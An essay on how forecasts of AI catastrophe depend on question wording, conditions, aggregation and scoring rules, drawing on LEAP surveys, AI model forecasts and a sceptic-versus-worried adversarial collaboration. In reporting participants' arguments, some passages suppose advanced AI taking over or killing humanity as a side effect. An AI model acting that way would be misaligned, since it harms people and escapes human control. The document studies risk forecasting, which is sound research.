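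Such rules matter when an event almost satisfies them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers Wave 9 of LEAP (May and June 2026), reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though many newspaper readers would have said that the event had happened.

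Even carefully worded questions can be ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about how much lesson time American pupils would spend with AI tutoring tools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

The probability people give depends most on the size of the event they are asked about. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Either condition is enough, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts' median for 2050 was 1% or 5%, depending on what they assumed about AI progress. A journalist could truthfully write either that experts expect an AI disaster or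 that they think one very unlikely.

### Setting the horizon and the conditions

For the larger catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts made without any of these assumptions come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

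| What the experts assumed | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Nothing about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes the difference between slow and rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The same person could also answer 0.08% or 10% without changing their mind, depending on whether they were answering the question in the top left of the table or the one in the bottom right.

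A person's forecast without assumptions should be an average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave the three figures for 2050 would be giving rapid progress a 25% chance, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. This is only a rough check on the panel, because LEAP also has a "moderate" scenario and a group's medians don't have to fit together as one person's forecasts do.

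A conditional forecast covers everything that tends to accompany the condition, so the gap between 1% and 5% may not equal the risk that faster progress would add. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that if voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is already bad, then "the economy will be bad if Democrats win" can be a good forecast even if Democrats do the economy no harm. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more probable in a world where companies race and governments do not intervene, and both of those could be dangerous in themselves. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially" identify the added risk.

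Conditions have a similar effect on narrower questions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Conditional questions can also cover benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the next wave of LEAP, the experts' median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

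### Choosing and preparing forecasters

LEAP's organisers invited highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. People who accept such invitations may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. That movement has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and found that this barely changed the results. But weighting can correct only for traits the organisers measured, and experts willing to spend 44 minutes on a survey about AI, the median time, may hold different views from those who are not.

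Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in techniques such as using base rates and averaging several estimates improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% in a series of geopolitical tournaments. LEAP instead gives its panellists background information and past data with each question, which can introduce errors. When the organisers asked what share of American work hours would involve generative AI in 2030, they told panellists that the current figure was 2%, but a later draft of the study they had relied on implied about 4%. The median forecast was 18%, and it is not known how starting from 4% would have changed it.

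For quantities like this one, the organisers ask each panellist for three numbers and a written explanation. The typical expert gave 9%, 18% and 28% of work hours, meaning a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. The three numbers let the organisers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Over all such questions, the two contributed almost equally to the spread of forecasts.

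### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation consists largely of tasks.

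Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes a probability or a number of years. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 50% chance of happening, while others estimated how likely it was to happen within 50 years. Those given a fixed number of years tended to give later forecasts.

The survey's questions about extinction show the same kind of inconsistency. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group was asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more probable. As in Tversky and Kahneman's example of an invasion of Poland, naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Another possible explanation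 is that people prefer round numbers. If many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, a slight shift in the answers can move the median from one to the other. The averages were closer, at about 16% and 19%. A third group answered the first question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

People have particular trouble expressing very small probabilities. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) reported that American teenagers put their own chance of dying within a year at almost 19% on average, when the true rate was below 0.1%. Many answered 50%, perhaps to say they had no idea.

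The organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk asked American college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 in two formats. The median answer was 2% when the question asked for a percentage. It was about one in 30 million when the question asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples of rare events whose odds are known. The first median is 600,000 times the second. A box for percentages encourages whole numbers, so someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1 or 2. But a list of rare events such as lightning strikes also encourages people to place extinction among them. Neither figure is therefore a reliable measure of what the public believes, and a poll that reports only the percentage will make the public seem much more worried than one that reports only the odds.

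### Combining the answers

Reporting a panel's view as one number requires choosing how to combine its members' forecasts. Suppose nine members of a ten-person panel give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the tenth gives it 91%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is 10%. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives about 2%.

One careless or extreme respondent can't easily move the median, which is a good reason to use it in a survey. But if nine of ten respondents answer 1%, the median is 1% whatever the tenth answers, so it can hide a worried minority. A minister who thought each of the ten equally likely to be right should act on the mean. In the AI Impacts survey, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% and the mean was about 16%, so a sceptic could accurately cite the median and a campaigner the mean from the same answers.

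LEAP mostly reports medians. It uses means when the answers have to add up to 100%, because medians often don't. Imagine three people who divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second person | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Third person | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 37% | 30% |

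The medians add up to only 50%, as if half of the possible futures had gone missing.

A single figure does not show how much forecasters disagree. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

### Scoring

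LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey they complete, whatever they answer, and adds prizes for accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, the organisers measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

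The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. If the event happens, the score is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the score is q². By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The choice of q doesn't affect the last term. The first term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. Reporting one's actual belief therefore gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 20% expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 20% and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

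Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Many rules that look natural lack it. If the score were the plain difference instead of its square, someone who believed the probability was 20% and reported q would expect a score of 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is lowest at q = 0, so forecasters would do best to report 0% for every event they thought unlikely.

Even under a proper scoring rule, prizes can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. Suppose a contest covers ten independent events, each with a 5% chance, and pays only the person with the best score. A contestant who reports 0% for all ten has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of a perfect score, which an honest contestant who reports 5% can't match. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts in this way.

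A more serious weakness of the Brier score is that it barely distinguishes between small probabilities when the event is rare. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.001², or 0.000001, and one who said 1% scores 0.01², or 0.0001. The difference is only 0.000099, about a thousandth of the average score of roughly 0.1 that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report for the best AI model they tested on ordinary questions in 2025. Someone who believes 0.1% but reports 1% to seem prudent, or to alarm people, therefore barely worsens their expected score.

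Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. If the rare event occurs, this rule separates the two forecasters much better than the Brier score does. The penalties are 6.9 for 0.1% and 4.6 for 1%, whereas the Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.980. But the forecasters can be told apart only if the event occurs or has a great many chances to occur. The chance that none of 500 independent events happens is less than 1% if each has a 1% chance, and 61% if each has a 0.1% chance. Insurers can tell these risks apart because they have thousands of comparable cases. Nobody can collect 500 independent chances of human extinction, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

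### Asking people to predict other people's answers

An organiser who can't wait until 2100 to reward forecasters can instead reward them for agreeing with other forecasters. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues developed, members of one group predict the median forecast of another group that they can't talk to. A forecaster who expects the other group to think carefully has a reason to do the same, because the evidence is the main thing the groups have in common. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used this method for long-run questions, as Hadshar describes.

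People can be good at such questions. In surveys covering American presidential elections between 1952 and 2008, there were 77 state contests in which voters' own intentions pointed to a different winner than the same voters' expectations did, and the expectations were right in 60 of them. But voters know how their friends and neighbours plan to vote, and nobody has comparable information about 2100. Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters no reason to report an unpopular view that they think is correct, and if they all make the same mistake, they all get full marks.

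A question about other people's answers is also easy to misread, as happened with LEAP's best-known early result. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by 2030. The organisers asked experts to predict what *percentage of LEAP panellists* would choose this scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answer as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the scenario by then.

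The two can differ greatly. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average prediction for the vote is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%.

LEAP scores forecasts of the panel's vote by squared error, so a forecaster's best answer is the average of the votes she thinks possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 23%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would give the same answer.

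Two readers spotted the problem in November 2025. The institute corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One reader had also pointed out that "most closely matches" is weaker than "happens", since a panellist must choose the nearest of three descriptions even if none fits well.

The correction can't show how the panellists understood the question. The descriptions of the scenarios ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had answered as though the organisers had asked for a probability. So the 23% is probably a mixture of answers to different questions. The institute had a sensible reason for its wording, since anyone can count votes in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. But it could have kept that wording and also asked panellists for their own probabilities.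 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in a later wave the institute did ask panellists when they expected the rapid scenario.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It began with four of the most capable models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median. Because models don't tire, the institute can ask them about far more events, horizons and conditions than it could ask a human panel.

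The table compares the models' first forecasts with those the LEAP experts made a few months earlier. Both sets concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity, though the questions were not identical.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' forecast for the next 12 months was 0.01%. Their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute also asked each model to assume that AI abilities would improve faster over the following six months than it predicted, reaching a level that, by its own estimate, had only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This assumption raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42.

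An organisation that specialises in precise questions can still summarise other people's answers inaccurately. When the institute announced AIRO, it said Dario Amodei put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly" and had no date.

The case for taking AI models' probabilities seriously is based on their record with ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems drew level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting, in July 2026. One system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the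 institute has to estimate how well people would do now. Dominus (2026) objects that a system could do well on the market questions mostly by staying close to the current market price, which forecasters are shown. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August had reliably beaten that price, and there is no such price for human extinction.

Even if the models are as good as the best people at ordinary questions, that would tell us little about their accuracy on rare events, because the Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. A model that reported 1% whenever the true probability was 0.1% would worsen its expected score on those questions by only 0.000081. Two models could therefore tie on ForecastBench even if their probabilities of a catastrophe this decade differed by a factor of ten.

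Agreement between forecasters doesn't establish that they are right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two commercial AI forecasters for the chance that the American rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could have reasoned from the same published evidence and made the same mistake. AIRO's models come from only two companies and can read the same web pages, possibly including LEAP's results, so their four forecasts are not independent. The institute also selects the most capable models available, so the dashboard's figure could jump when a new model joins, even if the danger hasn't changed.

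Questions about AI catastrophe also differ from those on which the models have done well. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there are now studying the problem with a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do in the real world.

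Forecasts of AI itself have a poor record too. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. One of his examples is the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Good forecasters should see one in twenty of their 5% events happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of a problem, but a run of surprises in the same direction is stronger evidence. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. The LEAP experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so if forecasters also give rapid progress too low a probability, their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low as well.

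## What happened when sceptics and worried experts examined their differences

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether forecasters would still disagree after having to explain their views to each other, which a survey can't show. In 2022 it put superforecasters and specialists into teams and offered prizes for good explanations. In 2023 it paid 22 people with opposing views to spend eight weeks examining why they disagreed about AI. Both times, most of the gap between their forecasts remained.

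### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. The organisers recruited some participants through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. In it, they asked volunteers about their views on existential risk and told them that teams would write explanations meant to persuade others. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were specialists, but only about 30 of the specialists worked on AI.

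Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They revised their forecasts throughout. For forecasts about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's answers.

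Hadshar lists the arguments that the teams recorded. People who thought the risk was low pointed out that millions of humans live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. More worried participants argued that an AI might destroy humanity as a side effect, by using up resources people need or by making the planet too cold for them.

After four months of discussion, the AI specialists' median forecast for extinction by 2100 (3%) was still about eight times the superforecasters' (0.38%). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Later scoring hasn't shown which group to believe either, because the two did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according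 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of each group, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists. If people with this skill also forecast the distant future more accurately, their lower figures deserve more trust. But the top fifth included only five AI specialists, and superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may know each other's habits.

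The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only once, in a survey after the tournament that asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

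Some people thought the discussions had been too poor to be a fair test. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes several complaints. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that teams exchanged fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, another participant, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted to having half forgotten that intelligent people thought recent AI was mostly hype, and to being unprepared to argue with them as a result. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were hearing the arguments about extinction for the first time, and had only a couple of months to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

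If these critics were right, well-chosen participants with more time for a single question should have come closer together.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began looking for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

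The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics received a reading list that included essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

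The organisers defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, in which the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike the usual definition, theirs excluded a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI.

### How far the two sides moved

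During the project, the median sceptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. How much the gap narrowed depends on the measure. The last row of the table uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.

| Distance between the medians | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
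| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Ratio | 250 | 167 | 33% |
| Log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

Measuring the gap in percentage points makes sense for calculating expected harm, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do, because each point adds the same amount. But even a large proportional change in the sceptics' estimate barely changes the gap. If their estimate had risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the other group's stayed at 25%, the gap would have shrunk only from 24.9 points to 24.

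The ratio would have fallen from 250 to 25 in that case. A weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether one asks about the probability of a catastrophe or of avoiding one. The groups' starting probabilities of *avoiding* a catastrophe were 99.9% and 75%, a ratio of only 1.3.

The log-odds gap is the same whether the question is about a catastrophe happening or not happening, and it measures how much evidence separates the two sides. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is n times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't multiplies a person's odds of a catastrophe by n. At the end of the study, the worried group's odds were 208 times the sceptics', down from 333 times at the start. To reach 20%, the median sceptic would therefore need to see evidence 208 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% makes up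 39% of the narrowing in log-odds but 0.4% of the narrowing in percentage points.

Two people who agreed to split the difference would still have to choose a scale. The midpoint between 0.12% and 20% is about 10% if they average the percentages, but about 1.7% if they average the log-odds.

All three measures also rest on very few people. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. The worried group's median would have stayed at 25% if one person had not gone from 25% to 20%. The reason they gave was that the relevant people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected, rather than anything a sceptic had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react.

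Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the response of society or governments as a reason, including one whose forecast fell from 60% to 30%. Another gave the project's discussions as a reason, because they had made it seem more likely that AI could take over without immediately causing human extinction.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One who raised theirs had started at one in 100 million. During a call, this sceptic estimated a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects their forecast to rise on average should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The sceptic later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

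The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. The highest was 20,000 times the lowest, a far larger ratio than the one between the two groups' medians. The most worried sceptic's forecast of 2% was close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the other group.

### Misunderstanding and short-term expectations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The participants might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, disagreed about the longer run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

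The researchers tested for misunderstanding by asking everyone at the end to list the best arguments on each side. The lists mostly matched. The worried participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted arguments without real examples. The sceptics knew that the worried participants considered alignment a hard technical problem and thought competition would make companies careless.

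When the sceptics described the worried group's case, they left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed the omission. It matters because the two sides disagree about whether disaster or survival requires a long series of events to turn out a certain way.

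Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as a cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because a person can list an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do by 2030, learning what had happened by then should bring their forecasts for 2100 closer together. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 informative questions and turned the most promising into questions to forecast. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how their forecast for 2100 would change if it happened. On average, learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' forecasts. Several surprises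 together might close more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations.

### A thousand years and a wider set of disasters

The groups came much closer to agreement when the researchers, at one participant's suggestion, surveyed everyone about a different range of outcomes over a longer period, up to the year 3023.

The sceptics were about as confident as the worried participants that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 88%. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

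The survey then grouped together human extinction (whether people used AI to cause it, an AI intended it or it happened by accident), a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being caused by AI or its misuse. "Very low" meant an average life rating below 4 out of 10 in the median country. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance that none of these outcomes would happen within a thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 60%, so the chances of at least one happening were 30% and 40% respectively.

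| Event caused by AI | Sceptics | Worried group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Counting a wider set of outcomes by the same date cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6, although the gap in percentage points grows. Extending the time horizon as well then reduces both the ratio and the percentage-point gap.

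The sceptics' 30% and their 0.12% look hard to reconcile. Suppose that the 30% came from a constant yearly risk h. Then

(1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.7, so h is about 0.036%,

and the risk over the 77 years to the end of 2100 would be 1 − 0.7^(77/1000), or about 2.7%. The sceptics' 0.12% is less than a twentieth of that. Either it describes a narrower outcome, or the sceptics expected the danger to come later than a constant risk would imply, or both.

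Their answers for separate periods show which. These are the median probabilities that at least one of the wider set of outcomes would happen in each period:

| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The sceptics' 7.6% for the years before 2100 is almost three times the 2.7% that a constant risk would give, so they expected more of the danger before 2100 than a constant risk implies. Their medians for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole, but a constant risk that reached 40% would still give only 3.9% by 2100. Their 0.12% is so low because it covers only extinction and collapse lasting a million years.

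The groups did disagree about timing on the wider set of outcomes. The worried group thought the danger would mostly be over if people got through this century. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the worried group about the nine centuries after 2100.

The two groups also had different disasters in mind. This table adds up each group's medians for separate outcomes by 2100, so the totals are rough:

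| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | under 0.1% | 15.5% |
| Population more than halved, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being | 6.5% | 3% |

The sceptics put most of their probability on very low well-being, particularly through human misuse of AI, such as a worldwide surveillance state, while the worried group put most of theirs on extinction. The 30% and the 40% are therefore close partly because the survey counted quite different futures as the same event. The researchers also didn't ask for the chance of extinction alone over a thousand years, so it is unclear from these answers whether the sceptics thought extinction would come later or not at all.

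80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents the result as showing that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is true if "catastrophe" includes widespread misery, but many readers will take the word to mean extinction.

The worried group was also more hopeful about the best outcomes. Its median probability that by 2100 powerful AI would be widely used and typical well-being would be above 8 out of 10 was 38%, compared with 13.5% among the sceptics. The sceptics gave more weight to futures in between, with 25.5% on widely used powerful AI and well-being between 4 and 8, and 20.4% on powerful AI that people develop but don't widely use. The groups therefore disagreed about whether AI will have extreme effects of any kind, as well as about how dangerous it is.

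That helps explain why they gave such different dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future. Both groups were asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Only about ten sceptics answered, three of them with "never", so the exact year deserves little weight, but the gap of roughly four centuries is large enough to matter.

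The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting powerful AI by 2100 but human displacement 350 years later. They argued that many important tasks would remain even if AI did 95% of cognitive work, much as driverless cars handled ordinary roads long before they could handle everything. They expected physical skills to take longer than cognitive ones, and thought AI would need such skills to gain power over the physical world. They also thought that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The groups also differed sharply on economic growth. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070, while the median worried participant gave 43%. The lowest forecast in the worried group was higher than the highest among the sceptics.

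Although both groups expected powerful AI, the worried participants thought it could soon become a dangerous superintelligence, while the sceptics thought the tasks still left to humans would hold it back for a long time. They also disagreed about an AI's likely goals. The sceptics accepted that dangerous goals were possible, but saw no strong reason to think them much more likely than the many harmless ones.

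### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement is about how the world works in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought many things would have to go wrong for humans to die out by 2100. The worried participants started from the many species that disappeared after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humans to survive. One of them, under the alias Teshi, called these "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning.

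Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living alongside something more intelligent than they are.

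The worried participants also gave more weight than the sceptics did to theoretical arguments with several steps. One sceptic, alias Blake, told a worried participant that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Many sceptics said they would take the danger more seriously if AI systems demonstrated it.

This is the least tested of the four explanations. The researchers inferred it from what participants said about AI and did not ask for forecasts on other subjects. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that we would first need to know whether the worried participants trust long theoretical arguments in general. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

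Another reader suggested that the difference in style of argument comes from the positions rather than the people who hold them, so people who switched sides might also switch styles. Nobody has ever built an AI more capable than humans in every way, so a sceptic can point to the historical record. Someone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation usually takes several steps.

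### What 22 people can show

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general. They also chose the worried participants partly for their ability to present the case for concern, and people with that ability may be harder to persuade. Most of the sceptics were not AI specialists, and one called a question about the price of computing "completely outside of my area of expertise". But several of the worried participants had good public records of short-term forecasting, so the study was not simply a comparison of skilled forecasters with technical experts.

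The study also had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts over the same two months without talking to the other side, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news about GPT-4.

One commenter on the institute's summary thought the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates was strong evidence against the worried group's arguments. The commenter reasoned that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably is too. The commenter added that superforecasters have little to lose by admitting a mistake, while people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right. If the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%, the commenter would have read the study quite differently.

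That argument is only as strong as the superforecasters' record on similar questions. In the competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody knows how well their skill extends to forecasts about 2100, and someone who usually does well by expecting little change may be slow to notice an exception. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade most of the worried group, so the same reasoning would count against the sceptics' arguments too.

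Joint studies rarely convert either side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars who took part in such projects said about their own and their adversaries' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. By that standard, the AI participants were not especially stubborn, since 15 of the 22 changed their numbers, not counting corrections of typing errors, though most of the changes were small.

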